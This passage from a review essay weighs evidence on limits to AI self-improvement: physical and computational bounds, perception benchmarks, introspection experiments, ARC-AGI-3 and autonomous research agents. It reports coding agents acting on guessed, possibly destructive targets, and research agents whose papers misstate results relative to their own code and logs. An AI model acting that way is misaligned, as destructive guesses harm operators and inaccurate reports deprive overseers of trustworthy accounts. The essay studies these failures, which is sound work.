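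2. As observations come in, it updates these weights by the standard rules of probability.
3. It chooses the actions with the highest expected long-term reward, and explores only when what it might learn seems worth the cost.

The Legg–Hutter score measures intelligence as average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. By definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI, though others may beat it at particular tasks. Even AIXI has to gather data, so the theory also gives a limit on how quickly any system can learn from experience.

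AIXI is an upper limit, but no computer can run it. Programs can get closer to it with more computing power, though the simplest of these need rapidly growing amounts for each further step. The theory therefore doesn't identify a level at which a real system must stop improving. AIXI is also an awkward model of self-improvement. It considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so it cannot model itself as part of the world, let alone consider rewriting itself. Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension that deals with agents inside their environments.

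Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict varied text may approximate the ideal predictor at AIXI's core. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking current methods well past the human level, though they don't consider the argument conclusive. Zenil and colleagues disagree that such training approximates the ideal predictor. They gave 26 language models sequences of digits generated by simple programs, and compared the models' predictions with those of a counting rule closely related to Laplace's. An ideal mixture that gave this rule a tenth of its initial weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

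That is good evidence that ordinary language models are far from ideal on this kind of sequence when used as plain predictors. It is weaker evidence about the systems that do AI research, which can write and run a program to test a guess about the pattern. The models tested also had at most 35 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading laboratories.

### Problems too large to solve exactly

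Some problems have definite answers that take too long to find. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a list of cities. For this and many other problems, every known exact method can take drastically longer as the problem grows. Most researchers believe this is unavoidable, but nobody has proved it (this is the question of whether P equals NP). Some sceptics conclude that even a far more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger problems than we can, and would gain little from doing so.

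Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that these results concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. When a problem stays hard, it can often be replaced with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor. Chess and Go are also computationally hard, but machines beat us at both without solving either game.

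The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that such a limit would plausibly apply to brains as much as to computers. A machine can surpass us without solving every hard problem efficiently if it has better rules of thumb than ours.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to self-improvement. If a human team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, then that AI could build one of about 2.8 given the same time and hardware. That second AI could build one of 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. As Gwern points out, Naam holds resources fixed. If every round had twice that fixed amount of computing power, the series would level off at 8. If each system built on its predecessor's work instead of starting afresh, the same rule of difficulty would slow growth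 without capping it, as in Bostrom's formula.

Searching harder can bring diminishing returns. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 different positions. Stockfish was as likely to find a best move after examining about 8 million possibilities as after a billion. (A much longer search determined which moves were best.) Yet AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself, decisively beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match, so the plateau was a limit of one way of searching rather than of chess.

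For some problems, even a roughly correct answer is believed to be too hard to compute, and good encryption relies on problems that are hard in nearly every case. Nobody knows whether designing better AI is similarly hard. Researchers have so far kept finding useful improvements without looking for the best possible design, which suggests that it isn't.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until they ruin a forecast. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with a point whose position each second is the square of its last position, minus 1.9. If a forecaster knows the starting position to within one ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise extends this only to 74 seconds, because each tenfold gain in precision adds about four seconds. Even a measurement at the smallest length that physics is thought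 to allow would make the forecast last only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds.

This limit is fundamental because no measurement is perfectly precise, and it can be low. The paper cites 2019 research that put the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere did worse than predictions based on the historical climate. They suspect that chaos in the brain also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

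*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally more intelligent than we are. That conclusion depends on defining intelligence as the ability to predict and plan, and on judging prediction by its hardest cases. Heninger and Johnson are more careful, noting that in many chaotic systems the averages remain predictable even when the details don't, as with climate and weather, though in some the averages also shift unpredictably. Engineers can also design a system not to behave chaotically, or keep correcting it as it runs.

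Improving an AI model mostly means running experiments and looking at the results, which doesn't require a long forecast of anything chaotic. Chaos matters more for the most ambiguous decisions, such as what will be worth building in five years, because they depend on how whole societies behave. It could severely limit foresight there, and anyone making such decisions would have to check and revise them often.

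### How far off the physical limits are

Physics limits any computer, whatever its software. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from the quantum-mechanical result that a system with energy *E* needs at least a time of *πħ*/2*E* to flip a bit, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2*π*. Converting all the mass of a one-kilogram computer into usable energy would therefore allow at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't change the total. No one knows how to build such a machine, so this figure is only an upper bound.

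Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so they could become about three million times more efficient, although present chip technology might allow only a 200-fold gain.

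Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), fetching a single bit from memory takes more than 30 times as much energy as a typical low-precision operation. Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information, and Lloyd notes that any computation can instead be done in reversible steps, which allow the inputs to be recovered from the outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports no known fundamental minimum for the energy such computations need, at least in classical physics. It is still uncertain whether anyone can build practical reversible computers at scale.

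In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) combine estimates like these into a total for "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. They also convert this total into capability jumps the size of the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each jump has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Remaining room for growth | Equivalent jumps in capability |
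|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹² times | 4 |
| Better chips | about 10⁶ times | 2 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | about 10⁵ times | 2 |
| More chips, powered by all the sun's output | a further 10⁹ times | 3 |

The total is about 10²³ times with energy from Earth and 10³² times with all the energy of the sun, which amounts to only 8 to 11 jumps. If the relationship between computing power and capability continues to hold, the physical ceiling is far above present systems but not unimaginably many generations away.

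The software estimate matters most for self-improvement, since AI can change software without waiting for factories, but it is also the least certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that training an AI on a par with top human experts would take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a human brain performs while growing up. They then guess that learning could become another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times more efficient than it is in people. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to train such a system, the remaining room for improvement would shrink by a factor of 1,000, or one jump. They call their numbers very rough and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

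## Experiments on perception and forming new concepts

Physical limits are so far above present systems that any nearby ceiling would have to come from the systems themselves. One candidate is shallow perception. Perception here covers three abilities that researchers can test separately in models: telling fine details apart, forming concepts that nobody has supplied, and detecting their own internal states. Most measurements are of vision, where otherwise capable models still make simple mistakes.

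### How a model loses a detail

A model that accepts pictures has an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a series of visual tokens. Each token is a list of numbers describing part of the picture. Another layer converts the tokens into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them along with the question.

Detail can disappear at several points. If software shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, a two-pixel gap between shapes becomes half a pixel and may vanish. The encoder usually processes the picture without information about the question, so it may blur the detail needed to answer it. The language model may also fail to use a detail that the encoder kept.

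*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time on very simple questions about shapes, such as whether two circles overlap, how many times lines cross, and which letter in a word has a ring around it. The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. Some became nearly perfect once the shapes were further apart.

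To find out where the detail was lost, the researchers trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output in two small open models. The classifier answered the circle and line questions with more than 99% accuracy, so the encoders had kept the information and the language models had failed to use it. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports a similar loss for spatial direction.

This matters for the question of a ceiling because better training can fix a model's failure to use a detail that its encoder has kept, but by the data processing inequality, no later stage can recover a detail that the encoder has discarded. But the classifier experiment covered only small models and very plain pictures, so larger models may lose details elsewhere.

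### How well current models see

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tests visual skills that children have before they can talk. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On one task, tracing lines through their crossings, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% while most other models scored zero. A gap that large between models of the same period suggests a difference in training or design rather than a limit of neural networks.

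Three later tests give a fuller picture:

- Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, wrote 85 questions that nobody can answer at a glance, such as following a rope through a tangle. A program drew each layout, so the right answer was certain, and an image generator made it look like a photograph.
- Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, ran six leading models on 55 existing tests. They included the 2024 shapes test and BabyVision, but pooled the results with those of related tests.
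- Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, and left out questions that models already found easy.

| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, 2024 (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues) | 78% | 100% expected |
| Scanning, tracing and comparing, July 2026 (Zhang, Tao and colleagues) | 11% | 96% |
| Fine discrimination, September 2026 (Rasheed and colleagues) | 86% | 97% |
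| Counting, September 2026 (Rasheed and colleagues) | 83% | 94% |
| Reading text, September 2026 (Rasheed and colleagues) | 98% | 98% |
| Questions easy for people and hard for models, November 2026 (Su and colleagues) | 66%, best of three tries | 100% by design |
| Counting questions from the November test (Su and colleagues) | 28%, best of three tries | 100% by design |

The two counting scores from autumn 2026 are both from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They differ so much largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. If a test leaves out tasks that models already do well, a low score is partly a result of that selection. The November test is good evidence that clear failures remain, but it can't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

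It also shows that some of them are disappearing quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 7 of the 25 line-tracing questions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 21. Counting improved too, but only from 11% to 28%.

Some of the remaining errors would matter to a scientist. One picture contained a speech bubble with the nonsense word "cirto". All four models that Su and colleagues examined read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", the word one would expect in a bubble of that shape. New concepts often begin with an observation that doesn't fit, which a system would miss if it replaced the observation with a more likely one. Su and colleagues don't know how common this kind of error is.

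These weaknesses in perception are a more serious obstacle to AI in medicine than to AI that improves AI. AI researchers spend much of their time with code, logs and charts. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on charts and documents, compared with 89% for people. On microscope images of diseased tissue, it scored 24%, compared with 82% for people.

### Zooming, cropping and measuring

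People answer a hard visual question by looking back at the picture many times, whereas most models encode it once, then reason about the result. Extra reasoning doesn't make up for this. In the test by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 10.6% at its highest, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. At the lowest setting, the model scored the same with the picture removed.

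*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) suggests one reason. As a small open model reasoned for longer, it got worse at judging statements about the picture, until it was almost guessing. After training that rewarded it for judging such statements correctly as it reasoned, its score stayed at around 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5. At least in that model, training could largely remove the decline.

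Tools help more. Zhang, Tao and colleagues let three coding agents write and run their own image-processing programs, and the agents solved 25%, 38% and 51% of the questions. The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had solved only 3.5% without tools. The programs worked well for comparing a shape with a template but badly for following a path, and no agent ever counted tangled loops correctly.

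In one failure, a program mistook a shadowed hedge in a maze for a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent had the drawing but accepted the route, although a person would have seen the mistake immediately. Checking a tool's output requires some of the same visual perception that the tool was meant to replace. The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes per question, compared with about half a minute for people.

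Tools cost less to use on simpler tasks. Rasheed and colleagues found that models count better if they first mark each object and then count the marks, and that this kind of tool use added only 4% to 20% to the cost. Specialised programs can also outline objects or estimate distances for a general model. So far, tools have closed much of the gap on questions that somebody can turn into a reliable calculation, but less of it on cluttered, realistic images. The July results are already dated because laboratories have since released several stronger models.

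### Failures of sight that looked like failures of reasoning

Some apparent limits on reasoning are partly limits on perception. The best-known case is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by François Chollet, who also argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Many researchers took the scores as a measure of reasoning because people find the puzzles easy and models long did poorly on them.

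*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two abilities on three similar but simpler sets of puzzles. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description could not give away the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle using the descriptions.

In one set of puzzles, the task was to work out which objects make a board light up. The small model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% of them unaided and 34.5% with its own descriptions. It solved 82.5% with descriptions by the stronger GPT-4o, which solved 93% by itself. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from perception rather than reasoning.

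Wang and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed about 80% to perception. That share is probably too high, because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake. When a model misread a grid, they couldn't tell whether it would also have got the rule wrong. In a sample of 50 puzzles from the set closest to ARC, descriptions cut GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Even with descriptions, it solved only 20% of the full set.

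The original puzzles are no longer much of an obstacle, so the mixture of poor sight and poor reasoning that held earlier models back was not a ceiling. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the puzzles as pictures and trained a vision model only on ARC data. It scored 60.4% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, which is close to the average human score. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

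Many systems receive the grids as rows of numbers, a format that Wang and colleagues point out is much harder for people than the coloured picture. These scores therefore don't show that models now see the grids as people do. A system can barely perceive a problem in one form and handle it easily in another. Much of the data in AI research already comes as text and numbers, so weak visual perception is again less of a handicap there.

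### Concepts that nobody has written down

The abstraction barrier, which would confine models to recombining human concepts, is a more serious candidate for a ceiling, but there is much less evidence about it. Genewein and colleagues credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation can rearrange symbols but cannot discover new basic concepts without an "experiencing agent" that connects the symbols to physical reality. Without one, a model might exceed humans only in speed and memory.

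Lerchner's claim depends on what "experiencing agent" means. If it means anything that takes in raw measurements and tests its ideas against them, a program connected to instruments might qualify, and the barrier is a fault of present training. If the agent must be conscious, the limit could apply to every computer program, but that is a claim about the philosophy of mind that tests of what models can do wouldn't directly settle.

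The thought experiment by Genewein and colleagues about a model trained only on writing from before Newton is less decisive than it first appears. No human went straight from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took many people more than two centuries, with new mathematics and better instruments. A fairer test would require only a single step. For example, researchers could give the model Kepler's laws of planetary motion and records of falling bodies, and see whether it comes up with one force that explains both.

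Even that would be hard to run, because far too little writing survives from before Newton to train a modern model. A failure might only reflect the shortage of text. A present-day model could write more in the same style, but later ideas might slip in, and then a success would prove nothing. Another approach is to give a model raw measurements from a simulated world with invented laws and see whether it finds useful quantities that were never named in its training data. A clean success there would count strongly against the barrier, at least for worlds simple enough to simulate.

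The available evidence is less direct. In the digit-prediction experiment by Zenil and colleagues, language models that couldn't write code were poor at finding a rule in raw data. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) argues that the problem lies in how these systems are designed and that scale alone will not fix it. It says physicists reason with ideas like conservation laws, while language models "still operate on surface statistics". It also mentions early signs that some AI systems can represent higher-level scientific concepts.

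The description "surface statistics" is hard to reconcile with what models have done since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. It also improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Genewein and colleagues themselves cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects among them, as an example of AI finding solutions beyond its training data.

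These results are new, but a new result doesn't always require a new concept. A proof about prime numbers can be original while using only ideas that mathematicians already had, and solving an ARC puzzle usually means combining familiar ideas such as rotation and symmetry. AlphaGo Zero is perhaps a better example of forming new concepts, because it had no human concepts of good play to copy, but Go has complete rules and a clear winner.

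New concepts are also harder to evaluate than proofs. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in minutes, but people can tell whether a concept like "force" was worth inventing only from what they later manage to explain with it.

### Waiting for the experiment

Genewein and colleagues also describe an "Embodied Bottleneck". A system might propose new physical laws at digital speed, but it would have to test them in the physical world, where chemical reactions take time and heavy objects move slowly. Some things, such as a newly designed organism, are too complex to simulate accurately. If progress depends on new concepts that must be tested physically, it can go no faster than experimental science.

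*Physical AI* (2026) similarly treats hands-on exploration as a necessary route to general intelligence in the physical world. It says an artificial experimenter would have to decide which uncertainties are worth an experiment, design tests that distinguish between rival explanations, and record failures and the conditions that produced them. None of this is obviously beyond a machine. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that, with a good harness and enough time, the model came close to the maximum score on many separate tests of acting in an environment. Longer tasks, recovery from failure, and the time, cost and safety of real-world work remained difficult.

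How much the bottleneck limits self-improvement depends largely on what is being improved. A new chip has to be manufactured before anyone can be sure it works, and Genewein and colleagues apply the bottleneck specifically to loops that improve hardware. Testing a new idea about training requires only a training run, though that may take weeks and a lot of computing power.

They offer similar replies to the barrier. They suggest that large groups of AI systems could go further than any one system, and that models might learn concepts directly by acting and seeing what happens, in simulations or in the physical world. They think the latter may require a major change in how AI learns. Simulations would supply experience quickly, but only about what their designers understood well enough to program.

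### Detecting their own internal states

A model's internal state at any moment is a large set of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to particular concepts, and can add these patterns artificially. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic used this technique to test whether models can detect what is happening inside them. The researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, did so on only some trials, and recorded whether the model reported anything.

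Models sometimes reported an injection correctly and named the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have guessed that one was present, and it identified the concept of writing in capital letters. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which may have been embellishment prompted by the wording of the question. Some other models also succeeded, though less often.

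Trials without an injection are essential, because otherwise a model that always claimed to detect a thought would look perfect. They make up half the trials in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The paper also scores whether a model detects an injection separately from whether it can identify the concept when made to guess, since a model might be able to do only one of these.

If a self-improving system could use this ability to report which part of its processing had gone wrong, engineers or other models would need fewer experiments to find the fault. But it is much easier for a model to notice a strong pattern that someone has just inserted than to explain why it miscounts rings or misreads a word. Those faults are part of how the model normally works, so it may have nothing unusual to notice.

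Knowing what it is bad at may be a more useful kind of self-knowledge for a model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities in one evaluation. A model that knows it counts badly can mark the objects first, and one that knows it perceives images poorly can have another system check the maze.

Examining a model from outside can also substitute for introspection. Anthropic's experiment was possible only because researchers could already find and change the relevant patterns this way. An AI system doing research could do the same to a copy of itself, even if it couldn't sense its own states.

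### Whether perceptual depth sets a ceiling

Poor visual perception in AI models seems to be a fault of current designs. Encoders have kept details that language models failed to use, training has reduced some failures, and scores on the same task have differed enormously between models. Any particular camera or encoder can resolve only so much detail, but a laboratory can replace it, much as people use instruments to see what their eyes can't. The limits that remain mostly slow progress rather than cap it, and they slow research on AI itself fairly little.

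Poor introspection is also more likely to slow improvement than to stop it. Human researchers can't sense their own neurons, but they have made progress on brains and on AI by measuring from outside. A laboratory can examine a neural network in far more detail than a neuroscientist can a living brain, although researchers can have every number in the network and still not understand what the numbers do together.

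Concept formation is the exception, because here the comparison with human scientists is unfavourable to the models. People have formed new concepts from raw experience many times, which shows that it is possible, but not that a system trained mainly on their writing can do it. If such a system couldn't, it would be limited in any work that requires a new concept, and more text of the same kind would probably not remove the limit. Instruments, simulations and learning by experiment might. Nothing so far shows that a system with all three would still have this limit, and nobody has established how much AI research could continue without new concepts of this kind.

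## Experiments on ambiguous, unfamiliar and open-ended problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, drew the standard distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems in the 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. A well-structured problem has a definite starting point, set of permitted moves and test of whether a solution is correct. A chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in two moves has all three. An ill-structured problem lacks at least one. Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client has a budget and some vague wishes, nobody can list the possible houses in advance, and no test shows that a design is right.

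Simon thought such problems required no special kind of intelligence. The architect breaks the job into smaller and clearer problems, such as where to put the stairs, and discovers further requirements along the way. Much of the work is structuring the problem, and the rest may be fairly routine. On this view, AI can handle fuzzy problems if it can structure them itself. Ordinary tests hardly measure this ability, because whoever wrote the test has already structured the problem. Some recent experiments leave more of the structuring to the model, which may have to supply a detail missing from an instruction or even choose what to study.

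### Missing instructions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to incomplete instructions into three types: asking for the missing detail, stating an assumption and carrying on, and guessing without noticing that anything is missing. Guessing does the most harm when the agent can change or delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested it in DevOps, the work of keeping a company's software running, with 69 families of tasks drawn from real incidents. Within each family, the researchers kept the computer system and the correct action the same, but varied how clearly the instruction stated its purpose and target, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, a manager might ask an agent to remove the old database when two databases fit that description.

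The study covered five widely used set-ups of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. When an agent acted on the wrong thing, it was usually because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake would be very damaging had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour. This second result is more worrying, because a careful engineer guesses only when a mistake would do little harm, and otherwise asks.

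Training can teach an agent to ask clarifying questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. It could have scored 100% by asking every time, so the researchers also tested it on a mix of vague and complete instructions. There, it judged correctly 84% of the time whether a question was necessary.

The benefit of asking is harder to measure, since in most tests nobody answers. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates it from how often the same agent succeeds with the full instructions. If the agent succeeds in two out of three such runs, a run in which it asks for the missing information counts as two thirds of a success. This favours agents that ask, because it assumes the answer would supply everything that was missing, when people often don't know what they left out.

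Newer models do not improve steadily at handling ambiguous requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a weakness that had seemed fixed. Yet the same review quotes a test of professional work in which the model did much better than its rivals on alignment, largely because it asked for permission before acting on healthcare and insurance tasks. Asking for permission therefore seems to be a separate skill from understanding a request.

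Missing instructions are the mildest kind of fuzziness, because somebody has the answer and a one-line question can get it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a set of small turn-based video games in which the player has no instructions and nobody to ask. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and every game proved solvable.

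When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best score was 0.50%, according to Research & Development World. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, attributes the low scores to weak exploration, poor revision of hypotheses and inefficient planning, as well as weaker reasoning. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores come from ARC Prize's announcement on GPT-6.2 Astra.

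| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% in the adapted one. So it probably missed most of the points it did in the standard set-up because it lost track of what it had worked out, and changing the set-up was enough to fix that.

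In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people do. In a separate run where it could write code, it worked on a maze with guards much as Simon's architect works. It began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

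Part of the improvement may come from laboratories training models on similar games. The games are also simpler than real-world problems, since their rules never change, nothing happens by chance, and each has a definite goal, so a player can tell when it has won. ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Still, the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months shows that the early failures came from the models and harnesses of the time. A system can do well under rules it has never seen, even when nobody has told it the goal.

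### New problems with a definite test

Mathematics has unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. Waves from different places can combine into a sharp peak at a single moment, and the conjecture limits how sharp such peaks can be when averaged over a stretch of time. It also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to the following day.

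No model could have learned this proof from its training data, because no proof existed. So neither novelty nor great difficulty is a barrier by itself. But mathematicians had stated the question exactly and had known for decades that it mattered. In Simon's terms, the test for a solution was well structured, although the method for finding one was not.

In some AI research, the aim is to raise a known score by any means that works. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prominent papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the scoring programs and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, did so in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2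 were similarly unreliable.

Unreliability matters less when a program can pick out the successes. If one run in fifteen succeeds, 45 runs will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Runs in this study had budgets of 10 to 20 dollars, so a laboratory could easily afford 45 of them.

Newer models are also much better at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time counts as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, where 1 is the best human attempt at each problem. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

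Measured by computing time, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but measured by the final score they reach, it takes more than 14 months to double and has not accelerated recently. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but also that some answers may have leaked and that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with the test. Even if the results hold up, they concern only one part of research judgement, because the people who built the test had already decided which problems were worth solving.

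### Research without a fixed score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed score in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Their system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a broad topic in computer science and has it write a complete paper. Three agents built on models from early 2026 wrote 117 papers on 13 topics. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, almost exactly the average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Marks fell when AI reviewers could also see the code and logs.

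| Agent and model | Mark from the paper alone | Mark with code and logs | Results or methods in the paper don't match the files | Experiments too small to support the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

None of the papers reached the standard of a top conference. Codex's average mark fell slightly when the researchers repeated its runs on faster chips. The large differences between agents suggest that language models don't inevitably make up results.

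The AI reviewer that saw only the papers was also poor at judging human work. Its average marks for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' average marks for the same papers differed by 1.52. An AI system that learned from such a reviewer might write more convincing papers without getting better at research.

A more demanding test uses judges who know the question thoroughly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference. An agent tried to answer each question, and the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Since the findings were not public, the agent could not look them up.

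One question was whether the personality traits of a language model can be measured and controlled by changing its adjustable numbers. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data, without raising false alarms over harmless changes. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on using the model, separate credit for computing, and full web access. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

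The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. One grader called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few without success.

The agents did everything else quite well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. The trouble began when the first ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring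 faults in the logs:

- The agents misjudged what good research requires. They tested ideas on small data sets that were artificial or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without imagination. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
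- They did not back out of dead ends. The detector agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours and never tried a new one, with more than 100 hours left.
- They had a poor sense of time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

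The researchers repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness to check whether the harness or the model had caused the faults. Most of the faults recurred. This agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose. It did find a realistic data set, which the earlier agent had used only at the very end.

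These results deserve some caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents were tested on only two questions, and they had to hand in a paper even if they failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the researchers say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just reasoned badly. But grader bias cannot explain faults like hand-picked data and a sweeping conclusion from a few failures.

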